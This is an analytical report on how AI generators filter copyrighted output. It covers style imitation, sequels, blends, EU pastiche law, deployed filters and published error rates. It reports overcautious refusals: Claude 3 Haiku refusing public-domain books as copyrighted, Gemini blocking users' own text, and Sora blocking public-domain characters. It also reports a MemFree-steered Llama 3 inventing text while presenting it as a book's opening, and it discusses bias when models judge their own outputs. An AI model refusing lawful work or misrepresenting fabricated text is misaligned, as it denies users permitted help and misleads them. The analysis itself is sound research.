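One experiment could show whether self-checking is a problem for copyright in particular. Researchers would give the same prompts to generators from several companies and have copyright lawyers label the outputs without knowing which generator produced them. Each company's model would judge all the outputs, and the researchers would calculate $R$, counting a failure each time a model passes an infringing output.

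To control for how hard each case is, they should match each of the judge's own outputs with another company's output that the lawyers considered equally close to its source. They should also run the judge in the conversation that produced the output, in a new conversation, and in a new conversation that labels the output as the judge's own. A sibling model should judge the same outputs to show how much of any bias the company's models share.

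The sample would need to be larger than the 300 pairs proposed earlier for measuring agreement among lawyers. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between missing 10 percent of copies and missing 15 percent, researchers would need about 700 infringing outputs from the judge and 700 from other companies' models. Having three lawyers review them would cost about $175,000 at the pace and hourly rate assumed for the agreement study. Measuring wrongful blocks too would take a similar number of lawful outputs and double the cost.

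If $R$ were close to 1 in a new conversation but well above 1 in the original one, a developer could keep its own model as the judge and start a new conversation for each check. If $R$ were high in both, the developer should use another company's model. If the judge missed many copies no matter who made them, using an independent judge would matter less than using a stronger one or a better database of reference works.

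## Style imitation, sequels and blends of several works

Lawyers could label near copies for such an experiment fairly easily, but they would have more trouble with a picture in an artist's style, a sequel to a novel, or a creature that combines several artists' characters. These outputs can draw heavily on earlier work without closely matching any of it, and people disagree about whether AI systems should block them, warn users or leave the matter to courts. A warning, for example, has to show the user an earlier work, but there may be no single work to show when the output imitates a style.

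### Whether copyright protects style

US courts usually reject claims to own a style because they treat style as an idea. As Yi explains in *When Style Becomes Substance* (2026), anyone may paint a tree with leaves, but the size, colour and shape of the tree in one painting are protected. Under this rule, a new picture in the style of Odile's artist that contains none of her characters or compositions is lawful, and refusing to draw it would be a wrongful block.

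*Elements of Style* (Sobel, 2024) argues that the slogan "you can't copyright style" is at best meaningless and more likely wrong. "Style" can mean a genre such as pointillism, which nobody owns, but it can also mean the habits of one artist or the look of one picture. Sobel defines style as the combined effect of many expressive choices. Each choice may be free for anyone to use, but copyright can protect an original combination of them, so some of what people call style is protected expression. He is describing what courts do, not endorsing it.

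His main example is a 1987 case about a *New Yorker* cover by Saul Steinberg. The cover showed the world as a self-centred Manhattanite might see it, with a large city, a river, a plain rectangle for the rest of the United States, and Russia, China and Japan as small shapes on the horizon. Columbia Pictures advertised a film with a poster that imitated the cover but showed other landmarks from the opposite direction. The court ruled for Steinberg without a trial. It cited the sparse detail of distant objects, the drawing of windows and cars, the handwritten lettering and the treatment of the horizon, and called style "one ingredient of 'expression'".

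Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures supports Sobel less than it first appears to. Both pictures looked down over the edge of Manhattan and across a river to the world beyond, so they shared a composition as well as a style. Steinberg might well have lost if Columbia had used his style to draw an unrelated subject.

Courts are also inconsistent about which styles count. In 1978 a federal appeals court ruled that a wildlife painter who had sold the copyright in one painting of a cardinal did not infringe it by painting another. The court reasoned partly that a realistic picture of a bird leaves the artist few choices, and it suggested that a painter like Monet would have a stronger claim. Sobel replies that realism is a style too. No living cardinal is flat, motionless and shadowless against a pure white background, but viewers are so used to this way of painting birds that they overlook it.

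A checker that treats common features as generic, as Hacohen and colleagues propose, would make the same assumption. This often gives the right result, but it would favour an eccentric artist over one who made just as many choices within a familiar tradition.

Judges admit that images are particularly hard to assess. In a case about photographs, Judge Lewis Kaplan wrote that the distinction between idea and expression "breaks down" for visual works, since part of an artist's idea is to show a particular subject in a particular way. The Ninth Circuit has observed that a novel or film divides fairly easily into plot, dialogue, characters and setting, while music and art objects do not. A judge who breaks a picture into its elements may find only techniques that anyone can use, but otherwise she has to rely on her impression of the whole.

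CopyJudge and similar systems describe the parts of a picture in words, so they would probably clear most style imitations. In the earlier comparison of two mice, filtration removed Odile's heavy outlines and flat colour as techniques open to everyone. Sobel's argument implies that the checker should also ask whether the combination of outlines, palette, lettering and spacing is original. Nobody has tested whether a model can do that reliably. The task is harder because, as Sobel points out, image generators are especially good at reproducing resemblances that people can see but cannot easily describe.

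### A style spread over many works

A copyright claim normally concerns a single picture, even though an artist's style usually emerges from many. The painter Maya Hayuk, who arranges bright colours in triangles, quadrilaterals and circles, sued Starbucks over advertisements with similar arrangements. In 2016 a New York judge dismissed the case because Hayuk had not shown that any of the advertisements was substantially similar to a particular work of hers.

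Sobel notes that no federal appeals court has endorsed this one-work rule for visual style in a binding opinion, and he argues that the rule is arbitrary. Suppose a painter has sold 500 portraits separately, and an image generator makes a new one that closely follows her style without resembling any single portrait. Under the rule, she has no claim. Now suppose she has also published all 500 in a book, and a user asks for page 501 and gets the identical picture. Sobel thinks a jury could find that it infringes the book, much as an unauthorized sequel can infringe a novel without matching any one page.

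A picture can be too unlike each page of a book and still be substantially similar to the book as a whole, because a combination can be original when none of its parts is. But Sobel's example stipulates that the new portrait shares protected expression with the whole book, and he accepts that an ordinary prompt might rarely produce such a picture. His point holds for the logic of the rule, but a developer can't use it to estimate how often the problem arises.

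If he is right, a checker with a perfect set of reference pictures could still compare the wrong thing. It would also need information that image files don't contain, namely that the artist published the pictures as one book.

### OpenAI's rule on living artists

Developers have sometimes avoided the legal question by blocking requests. In March 2025 OpenAI added an image generator to ChatGPT that could imitate some artists' aesthetics when a user named them. In its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the company said it was taking a "conservative approach" and had added a refusal for requests for images in the style of a living artist. OpenAI had described the same refusal for an earlier generator, DALL-E 3, in 2023, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*.

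Within days, users had filled social media with pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio that Hayao Miyazaki co-founded. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a Ghibli-style portrait his profile picture. OpenAI told the press that it "permits broader studio styles" and praised the results as fan creations, Fortune (2025) reported. The White House also published a Ghibli-style picture of a crying woman who was being deported, according to the University of Sydney (2025).

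Miyazaki said in a 2016 documentary that he would never wish to use AI in his work, according to 404 Media's *Hayao Miyazaki, Who Said AI Is ‘Insult to Life Itself’*. He was alive in March 2025, so OpenAI's rule covered requests that named him. Requests that named his studio were allowed, though they could produce much the same picture.

ChatGPT didn't apply even this distinction consistently. In The Decoder's tests for *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*, some requests for Ghibli pictures succeeded and others drew a copyright warning. The outlet suspected that the warnings came from the language model's own behavior rather than a deliberate restriction. If so, users were getting legal-sounding refusals that OpenAI had not intended.

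It is unclear whether the refusal still applies. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) mention neither artists' styles nor copyright. OpenAI tests the newer generator on categories such as sexual content, hate, violence and political material. Both generators have a monitor model, so the company could enforce a rule on style if it wanted one. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* (2026) explicitly tells people who submit AI pictures to its stock library not to use artists' names, or phrases such as "in the style of", in their prompts.

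### Whether such a rule enforces the law

A ban on living artists' names blocks many lawful pictures and allows some that might infringe, because it doesn't test for similarity. Steinberg died in 1999, so the ban wouldn't apply to a request for a cityscape in his manner, even though his lawsuit is the best-known case in which a shared style counted toward infringement.

Artists have reasons to want the rule anyway. In 2022 a user trained Stable Diffusion further on 32 pictures by the illustrator Hollie Mengert and posted the model for anyone to download. Its pictures had new compositions but looked a lot like hers. Mengert could hardly sue over each picture, and she couldn't predict whether she would win. A user who types an artist's name is also asking for the style that makes her work valuable, and can usually get a usable picture by describing the subject instead.

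A refusal might also slow the flooding of markets that worried Judge Chhabria in the Meta case. That flooding threatens working artists' income, which would explain why OpenAI's refusal does not cover dead artists.

Users object that copyright deliberately leaves style unprotected so that artists can learn from each other. In a post on OpenAI's forum titled *Image Generation Policy Limits My Creative Freedom*, one complained that the system had treated an original drawing as an infringement because its style looked familiar. Odile's artist would have a stronger complaint, because under the rule the system would refuse her request for a sketch in her own style.

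Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behaviour at OpenAI, argued that employees of AI companies "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* noted that she didn't discuss copyright. Her argument fits style imitation better than near copies, because the law has usually already decided whether people may make a near copy.

A company may still decline to imitate living artists, as a human illustrator might, but it should present the refusal as a choice about its product. Telling the user that copyright forbids the picture would usually be false, and could lead people to believe that artists have broader rights than they do.

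### Measuring style, and what readers make of it

Programs can often recognize which artist's style a picture imitates. In *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists*, Casper and colleagues (2023) had Stable Diffusion imitate 70 professional digital artists, then used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to identify the artist. CLIP was right 81 percent of the time on average, compared with about 1.4 percent for random guessing. The test may overstate both models' abilities, because early versions of Stable Diffusion used CLIP to interpret prompts.

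Moayeri and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, looked at sets of pictures instead of single ones because a style is a pattern that recurs across an artist's work. They compared each artist with a reference collection covering 372 artists, then checked whether the artist's distinctive pattern reappeared in pictures from three generators. With simple prompts, only about 20 percent of the artists appeared to be at risk of having their styles copied. The two results are compatible because an imitation can contain enough clues to identify its target from a list without reproducing the pattern that sets the target apart.

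Neither test measures protected expression. A classifier that can identify Mengert's work could also identify Rembrandt's, which is in the public domain. But for a system that warns users, recognizing the artist may be enough. It could tell users that a picture closely follows a named illustrator's style and let them decide whether to credit her, hire her or change the picture.

According to PSALM's scores, some of the original writers' prose style survived after a model had stopped reproducing their words, but experiments with readers give a better idea of what imitation can do. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with writers trained in creative writing programmes. Both wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, and 159 expert and lay readers chose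 between them without knowing which were written by AI.

When the models worked from prompts alone, expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of individual authors, and the preference reversed. The table shows odds ratios, where 1 means no preference and a number above 1 means readers preferred the AI.

| What expert readers judged | Prompting only | Further training on one author's works |
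|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Quality of the writing | 0.13 | 1.87 |

Training and generation cost a median of $81 per author. AI-detection software flagged 97 percent of the excerpts produced by prompting and 3 percent of those produced by models given further training.

The excerpts were short, and the study didn't cover the work of turning them into a book. The readers also didn't judge whether an excerpt took protected expression from a particular novel. So the result is evidence of harm to authors' markets, which matters to fair use, but it provides little evidence about substantial similarity. A filter that searched for copied passages would release nearly all of this text, correctly under the usual rule that copyright doesn't protect style, and the authors would still face cheap competition from imitations of their writing.

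### Summaries and sequels

Users who ask for a summary or sequel normally name the source, so the system knows which work to compare the output with. The difficulty is judging how much of the story the output may take.

In *Baldacci v. OpenAI*, novelists allege that ChatGPT infringes their books by producing summaries, sequels and similar material. OpenAI asked a federal court in New York to dismiss these claims, arguing that the novelists hadn't attached word-for-word outputs to their complaint and that a summary by its nature can't be substantially similar to a full-length book. According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, the judge rejected both arguments. The judge found that the complaint referred to the outputs clearly enough for the court to consider them, and that a condensed version can take protected expression, such as character development and specific plot elements. A reasonable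 jury could find infringement if a summary captures how the author selected and arranged these elements.

The ruling only lets the claims proceed, and nobody has yet decided that a ChatGPT summary infringes. In the news publishers' case against Cohere, the court also accepted that an AI summary could plausibly infringe if it closely follows an article's phrasing, structure and stylistic choices, although the article's facts are free to use.

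The novelists have an older precedent. In 1993 a federal appeals court held that a book about the television series *Twin Peaks* could infringe the scripts because it recounted every intricate plot twist in the same order. A critic who writes that *Twin Peaks* is about a murder in a small town takes only an idea. The line between lawful and infringing summaries falls somewhere between these two cases, and Learned Hand thought nobody could fix a line of that kind.

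Ordinary word matching can't find the line. Suppose a model summarizes a 100,000-word novel about Odile in 500 words. Even if all 500 appeared in the novel in the same order, the ROUGE-L score could be no higher than

$$\frac{2 \times 500}{100{,}000 + 500} \approx 0.01$$

A threshold low enough to catch that summary would also catch almost any other English text, because common words alone would produce a similar score. A better check would count how many of the novel's events the summary repeats, as *COPYBENCH* did, and consider their order and detail.

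The count still wouldn't determine whether to block a summary. Students, reviewers and librarians need plot summaries, and publishers sell study guides full of them. Blocking every detailed summary would hinder a lot of lawful reading and teaching, but releasing everything would give users a condensed substitute for the book. Keeping summaries short by default might satisfy most users and take less from the author. The system could then warn only users who ask for every chapter in turn.

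It is harder for the system to make a sequel less similar to the original, because a sequel's appeal lies in the original characters. A user who wants another Odile adventure to read to her daughter would get the same text as one who plans to sell it, so blocking would stop both. A warning at publication would be more useful, but a model that only returns text usually can't detect when a user publishes it.

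Courts have neither presumed infringement nor ruled it out. In July 2026 a New York federal judge dismissed a freelance artist's claims that the publisher Hachette had used AI to make covers for Sandra Brown novels that were derived from his art. Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reported that he hadn't shown substantial similarity between his art and the covers. This is consistent with the novelists' case, because they persuaded a judge that specific plots and characters might have carried over, while the artist failed to show that his protected expression had. Alleging that Hachette used AI was not enough.

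### Blends of several sources

When an output draws on several works, a program can find it not substantially similar to any one of them, even though its most memorable features all came from other people's works. Suppose a generator draws a fox wearing the teapot hat of a mouse named Odile, a pirate cat's coat sewn from old sea charts, and a dragon's wings made of torn umbrellas. Three different artists created the mouse, the cat and the dragon. The system compares the fox with each character separately and warns the user if any similarity score is above 0.5, a threshold invented for this example. Each score could be below 0.5 because each character supplied only one of the fox's features, and the user would then get no warning.

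| Source | Feature in the new picture | Similarity score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odile | Teapot hat with a lit candle | 0.35 | Release |
| Pirate cat | Coat sewn from sea charts | 0.33 | Release |
| Dragon | Wings made of torn umbrellas | 0.31 | Release |

Courts also compare one claimant's work at a time. Odile's artist must show that the fox takes enough from her work, and she can't count the coat or the wings. Nobody owns the combination of all three, so releasing the picture may be legally correct. A filter that added up the borrowings would enforce a right that no artist has. It would catch the fox, but also many collages and pieces of fan art.

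The scores are still misleading. In the earlier example, a mouse on a beach with the same teapot scored 0.61 against Odile. The fox takes just as much of the teapot but scores 0.35, because the coat and wings fill the rest of the picture and don't match her strip. Hand wrote in 1936 that a copier can't excuse what he took by pointing to how much of his work he didn't take. But a score for the whole picture falls as he adds material that doesn't match, so anyone could get a picture with a borrowed feature below the threshold by adding borrowings from other people.

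A checker should therefore measure how much of each source appears in the picture, whatever else the picture contains. Comparing regions, as AMCR does, is one way to try this. The checker could then assess whether the teapot alone is a substantial part of Odile, but reasonable people would disagree about that. Here a warning has an advantage over a verdict, because the system can show the user all three sources and let her decide whether to credit them, ask permission or draw a different hat.

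The answer also depends on who owns the sources. In 1998 a federal appeals court considered a book of 643 trivia questions drawn from 84 episodes of *Seinfeld*, an average of fewer than eight per episode. The publisher argued that it had taken a trivial amount from each. The court added the copied material together because the episodes formed one continuous series, and said the publisher would have had a stronger case if it had copied from 84 unrelated programmes.

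Suppose the mouse, the cat and the dragon all appear in one artist's continuing strip. The fox now takes three distinctive features from a single series, so the artist's claim is much stronger, even though the drawing is the same. A checker would need data on which of its reference works belong to the same series. Legal commentators have criticized treating a series as one work because a longer series gives its owner a broader claim. A later court said this was less of a concern for the Harry Potter novels, which tell one coherent story. By that reasoning, three separate strips by the same artist would be harder to treat as one work than episodes of a single strip.

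### Why characters get different treatment

For fictional characters, courts are much more willing to look across many works. The Ninth Circuit set out a test in 2015 in a case about replicas of the Batmobile, Batman's car, which had looked different in the comics, the television series and the film. A character qualifies for protection if it:

- has physical as well as conceptual qualities;
- is delineated clearly enough to be recognizable whenever it appears;
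- is especially distinctive, with some unique elements of expression, and isn't a stock figure.

Odile would probably qualify. A picture of her in the cat's coat and the dragon's wings could then infringe even if it matched no panel of the strip. The fox is a different case because it only borrows her hat. A checker that compares pictures one by one might clear both images, while one that recognizes characters might flag both, so neither method is enough alone.

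Courts can also rely too much on recognition. In 1995 a California court stopped Honda from showing a commercial with a suave, tuxedo-clad hero, a grotesque villain and a car chase, because it was too similar to the James Bond films. The court believed viewers would immediately think of Bond. Sobel considers this a bad decision, because reminding people of a character isn't the same as copying protected expression. He doesn't object to comparing the commercial with several films, but he argues that they shared only a set of ideas.

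A model that checks whether a picture "looks like James Bond" could wrongly flag any man in a dinner jacket. Developers who block characters, as OpenAI did in its video generator Sora, would do better to check for the features that make a character distinctive than to check whether the output reminds people of the character.

### The European exception for pastiche

European law gives some imitations and blends a defence of their own. The latest ruling on it, from April 14, 2026, ended one stage of a long dispute over two seconds of music. The German producers of "Nur mir", a 1997 song, had looped a rhythm from a 1977 track by the band Kraftwerk. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026), a pastiche must:

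- evoke one or more existing works;
- differ noticeably from them;
- use some of their characteristic protected elements;
- engage with them in an artistic or creative dialogue that people can recognize as such.

That dialogue can be an open imitation of style, a tribute, or a humorous or critical response. The exception excludes concealed imitation and plagiarism, and it doesn't cover every creative reuse. The German courts still have to apply the definition to the song.

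The judges didn't say whether copyright protects style. As IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026) noted, they observed only that the exception concerns protected elements. An imitation that borrows none therefore needs no defence. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Emiliou, had gone further, saying that someone who closely imitates the style of a single work may be taking original elements, especially in combination. Sobel's view of US law is similar.

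Andres Guadamuz argues on his blog TechnoLlama that the definition fits much of what image generators produce, such as a picture of Superman in the style of the painter Caspar David Friedrich. Friedrich died in 1840, so only the use of Superman needs the exception. Guadamuz accepts that a memorized copy wouldn't qualify, and neither would a generic fantasy landscape, because it doesn't engage with anything specific. Migliore (2026), in *From Sampling to Generative AI*, thinks some of the Ghibli pictures could meet the conditions. She expects the main limit to be another rule of EU law, that an exception can't conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm its author's interests. The Court didn't mention that rule, and pictures that replace an artist's own sales could fail it.

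The ruling helps automated checkers in one respect, because the user's intention doesn't matter. It is enough if a person who knows the earlier work and has the necessary understanding would recognize the pastiche. This also suggests who must recognize a borrowed element, a question the furniture cases left open. A model given both works could at least attempt this test, whereas a US parody defence depends more on purpose and market effect.

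But "dialogue" is too vague to program easily. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *All you need is dialogue* expects national courts to differ over how broadly to read it, and notes that the definition of pastiche may now cover every parody too. The ruling also does not bind British courts. Mishcon de Reya's *The pastiche exception in copyright law* (2026) explains that a defendant relying on the exception under UK law needs a genuine imitation of style or a true medley.

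The fox could qualify as a pastiche in the EU, since a pastiche may evoke several works and people who know the three strips would recognise the hat, the coat and the wings. They would also have to see the fox as an open response to those strips rather than concealed copying. A title such as "After Odile" might be enough to show this, but the user would normally add it after the filter had run.

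## What deployed filters catch and what they wrongly block

AI companies filter text, code, music, video and images, and some of these filters are meant to stop copying. The companies publish very little about how often their copyright filters go wrong. Most of the public evidence is either user complaints or error rates that OpenAI measured on other kinds of forbidden content, such as violence.

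### Gemini's recitation check

Google's Gemini models sometimes stop in the middle of an answer because the text resembles something in their training data. Developers using Gemini in their own software then receive the code RECITATION instead of the rest of the answer. In the Google developer forum thread *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, Halas quoted the code's official definition, that the content "potentially contains copyright violations". According to Google Cloud's *Process blocked responses*, when a response is blocked, the developer receives no content, only the reason it stopped.

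Halas had asked Gemini to translate and modify text from Halas's own website. Every source Gemini cited for the supposed violation was a page on that site. When Halas asked how to identify as the owner, Halas was told that nobody could bypass the check and was advised to retry, adjust the safety settings or raise the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random.

Other developers have reported blocks on public records. Martin_Phee, in *RECITATION just started out the blue*, described extracting text from documents on the US Food and Drug Administration's website. He had processed 24,000 of them, including 3,000 the previous day, when Gemini 1.5 Flash began stopping repeatedly. Gemini cited a patent application that he wasn't using.

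In *finishReason*, Daniel described a legal assistant, built on the newer Gemini 3 Flash, that summarizes contracts, leases, and police and court reports that its users upload. In one case the user's documents and instructions came to about 256,000 tokens, and Gemini stopped after writing 347, with a message that the answer might resemble existing copyrighted works. The blocked response lacked a field that Daniel's software expected, so the software failed and the user saw only a generic error.

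These anecdotes can't show how often the check goes wrong, because people post on forums when something breaks. Martin_Phee's earlier 24,000 documents suggest that it had rarely interfered with his work. Some of the blocks may also have been less mistaken than they looked, because a document that anyone can download from a government website may still belong to the company that wrote it.

The complaints are consistent with one another, though. Leases consist largely of standard clauses, so a quotation from one will match many others. Filtration would remove those clauses before any comparison, but the check apparently skips that step. It also seems to treat text the user has just supplied the same as text the model has recalled from training. Google could ignore matches with the user's own upload, which would help Halas and Daniel. But a user who uploaded someone else's novel could then get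 a full translation of it, and an unauthorized translation can infringe copyright.

Raising the temperature is poor advice for this kind of work, because a lawyer who asks what a lease says needs the exact words. It would also help an infringer as much as Halas. More random wording breaks up the matching passages but keeps the plot and characters, so the filter could pass a close paraphrase of a novel and block an accurate quotation from a court report.

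### Matching code, text and music

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, has a narrower rule. According to GitHub's documentation, users can turn on a setting that compares each suggestion and the code around it with public code on GitHub. The comparison covers about 150 characters, or three or four lines. If Copilot finds a match or near match, it hides the suggestion. Users who prefer to see such suggestions can look up the matching projects and their licences.

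Copilot's check also doesn't filter out unprotectable code. Three lines that open a file and read its contents may match thousands of projects because there are few sensible ways to write them. Wrongly blocking them does little harm, because the programmer can type the lines herself. The larger gap is that the check would let through a program that copies the structure of someone else's software without repeating 150 characters of it.

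Microsoft offers similar checks to companies that build products on its Azure cloud service. One looks for known text, such as song lyrics, news articles and recipes. The other compares code with public projects on GitHub, but according to Microsoft's 2025 documentation, its index stopped at April 2023, so it could not match anything newer. Customers choose whether Azure blocks a match or only marks it. Recipes are an odd thing to match because US copyright doesn't protect a list of ingredients, though it can protect a cook's explanation of the method.

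*Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (2025) describes the same weaknesses in filters that remove copyrighted works from training data. These filters can exclude only what they detect, and the available databases are incomplete, always changing and split between countries. Automated systems also have difficulty distinguishing protected text from facts and legitimate quotations. Output filters that rely on a database have the same gaps in coverage and the same difficulty identifying protected text.

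In music, the usual tool is audio fingerprinting, which reduces a recording to the pattern of its strongest frequencies over time. It works well for finding copies of a recording, but a music generator normally produces a new performance, which has a different pattern even if the melody is the same. A fingerprint check would miss the kind of copying alleged in the "Stairway to Heaven" case, which concerned the composition. Universal Music's October 2025 settlement with the music generator Udio called for fingerprinting and filtering, so Universal evidently considers them useful.

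OpenAI went further with Sora, its video generator, which also produced sound. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), Sora blocked attempts to generate music that imitated living artists or existing works, and its systems checked prompts for such requests. A prompt check can stop a request for a Beatles song, but it can't detect when the generated music resembles one the user didn't ask for. Blocking imitations of living artists also goes beyond copyright, as OpenAI's similar refusal for pictures did. The company called perfect protection difficult and gave no error rate.

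### Sora 2 and characters that nobody owns

OpenAI launched the Sora 2 model and app on September 30, 2025. At first, users could make videos of protected characters unless the owners objected. Barkin's *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* explains that owners had to request a block on each character or report individual videos, and could not ask OpenAI to exclude everything they owned. OpenAI had told studios and talent agencies about the policy, but smaller creators might not have known they needed to object.

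Sora users made videos of SpongeBob SquarePants in a Nazi uniform, and Cartoon Brew reported that agencies and studios were warning their clients to opt out. In CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025), the law professor Mark Lemley predicted that many user-made videos of cartoon characters would infringe copyright.

On October 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, changed course in *Sora update #1* and promised to let owners specify how users could use their characters, "including not at all". He also hoped to share revenue with owners who allowed their characters to be used. He warned that the system might let through some videos it shouldn't and would take some iteration, but he didn't mention that it might also block videos it should allow.

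Within days, users were complaining about Sora's guardrails. Eight days after the launch, 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reported that Sora was refusing requests for Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh. When the reporter asked for Dracula hanging out in Paris, the app displayed a warning about "similarity to third-party content".

Dracula, Winnie-the-Pooh and Mickey Mouse are all in the public domain in the United States, at least in their original forms. Bram Stoker published *Dracula* in 1897. The copyright in the first Winnie-the-Pooh book, from 1926, ended at the start of 2022, and the copyright in *Steamboat Willie*, Mickey's first released cartoon, ended two years later. Some later versions are still under copyright. Disney owns the copyright in its drawings of Pooh and its later designs of Mickey, and the copyright in Universal's 1931 film of *Dracula*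 runs until the end of 2026.

OpenAI had a plausible reason for caution about Pooh, because a video model trained mostly on Disney's Pooh will probably draw that version when a user types the name, even if the user wants the bear from the 1926 book. But blocking the name also stops the lawful version, so the right response is to check the finished video for features that only Disney's version has. The case for caution is weaker for Dracula, because so many films and comics have drawn him in their own way.

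Sora closed before anyone could learn whether the filter improved. On March 24, 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that OpenAI was closing the app to save computing power and concentrate on other products. The app shut down on April 26, and developers' access was due to end on September 24, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Disney had agreed three months before the announcement to license more than 200 characters for Sora, and EMARKETER's *OpenAI to discontinue Sora app as Disney exits partnership* reported that Disney then withdrew. Under a licence like Disney's, a filter has to allow the licensed characters and still block everyone else's.

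Sora may return under another owner. 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by The Information, described talks between OpenAI and a startup that would adapt the model and sell it to filmmakers. The startup's founders include the film executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, who used to lead Sora. As of mid-October 2026, neither company had commented publicly.

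### The error rates OpenAI publishes

OpenAI measures wrongful blocks for some kinds of content. For its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), it ran thousands of difficult prompts through a version of the model without safeguards, then tested whether its filters blocked the right outputs.

| Type of content | Forbidden outputs missed | Permitted outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity or sexual content, no real person's likeness | 4.0% | 3.8% |
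| Nudity or sexual content, with a likeness | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.2% | 0.9% |

On self-harm, the filter had its lowest miss rate and its highest rate of blocking permitted videos, as one would expect if OpenAI had set a stricter threshold there. The card has no row for copyright. OpenAI published it on launch day, before tightening its rules on characters. These rates probably overstate how often the filter errs in everyday use, since even the permitted prompts came from people testing its limits.

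For images, OpenAI published more detail about missed outputs and less about wrongful blocks. Its April 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a test with prompts written to produce forbidden images. A separate AI model graded each image, and OpenAI took the consensus of ten judgments. The filter has two layers, one that reads the prompt and one that examines the image, and OpenAI counted how many of the forbidden images each would have stopped. The test covered both the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons and uses tools before it draws.

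| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden images, according to the grader | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87%) | 357 (77%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77%) | 222 (48%) |
| Caught by at least one of them | 658 (96%) | 406 (88%) |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

The thinking mode has lower catch rates, but it also produces fewer forbidden images because OpenAI trained it to turn bad requests into harmless images. In both modes, about 99 percent of the test images were either harmless or caught.

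The two layers work well together. If their mistakes were independent, about 20 images would have gotten past both layers in standard mode and 56 in thinking mode, close to the actual 27 and 58. Judges from the same developer often make the same mistakes, but these two layers examine different evidence. This advantage would mostly disappear for accidental copying. A request for a cheerful cartoon mouse contains nothing for the prompt check to catch, so the image check would have to recognize Odile on its own.

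The 96 percent shouldn't be read as a measure of how well a copyright filter would do. OpenAI gave no figure for copyright in this card or in its September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5. The grader is also itself a model, so the 685 leave out any forbidden images it missed. If it tends to miss the same images as the image check, the real catch rate is lower.

Neither card reports how many harmless images the filter blocked. A filter that blocked every standard-mode image would have caught all 685 forbidden ones, but it would also have blocked the 2,427 that the grader passed. OpenAI did report wrongful refusals for its GPT-4o image generator in 2025. The prompt and output filters alone avoided 95.5 percent of forbidden results and wrongly refused 5.9 percent of permitted requests. Letting the chat model refuse requests too raised the share of forbidden results avoided to 97.1 percent,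 but it more than doubled wrongful refusals, to 14.4 percent of permitted requests.

### Refusing books that anyone may copy

*SHIELD* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence on wrongful refusals for copyright reasons. It tested language models with requests for 100 famous English poems and the openings of 100 bestselling books, all out of copyright in most countries, and with similar requests for 50 protected books and the lyrics of 100 hit songs. Half of the prompts asked for a work by title, and the other half gave the model the work's first 50 words. The table shows the share of prompts that each of four models refused.

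| Model | Public-domain poems | Public-domain books | Protected books | Protected lyrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81% | 75% | 75% | 87% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.5% | 17% | 0% | 2.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.5% | 3.5% | 10% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 2% | 49% | 58.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku refused requests for public-domain books exactly as often as requests for protected ones, so users could not infer a book's copyright status from its refusals. In one example, a Claude 3 model refused to give the first 1,000 words of *A Tale of Two Cities*, which Dickens published in 1859, on the grounds that the novel was copyrighted. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused requests for public-domain books more often than requests for protected ones. Only GPT-4o separated the two groups reasonably well, but its refusals depended heavily on wording. It refused 98 percent of requests for a protected book by title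 and none of the prompts that supplied the first 50 words.

All of these models are long out of date, so we can infer little from the numbers about the models of late 2026. The kind of mistake they made is still instructive, because a model can't infer a book's legal status from how famous or literary it sounds.

Liu, Sun and colleagues built a program that compares a prompt with a collection of known protected works. If it finds a match, it checks on the web whether copyright still applies, then instructs the model to refuse or proceed. With the program, Gemini 1.5 Pro's refusals for protected books rose from 0 to 92 percent, and a small case study found no additional refusals of public-domain text. CopyGuard, the later tool that reads copyright notices, takes a similar approach. Both depend on someone having collected the relevant works, so they work better for Dickens and Harry Potter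 than for Odile.

A lookup also has to handle works whose copyright status varies by country. The researchers included 20 books that were protected in some countries but not others, and declined to say what a model should do with them. A global service could apply the law of each user's country, or refuse all users if any country protects the book. The second option is simpler but wrongly blocks readers in countries where the book is not protected.

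Some filters alter the output instead of refusing the request. One called MemFree steers a model away from any word that would continue a copied passage. When researchers applied it to Llama 3 and asked for the first 100 words of a Harry Potter book, the model began correctly, then made up the rest, including a new description of Mrs. Dursley. It still presented the result as the book's opening. A refusal would have been more useful, because the user would have known that something was missing.

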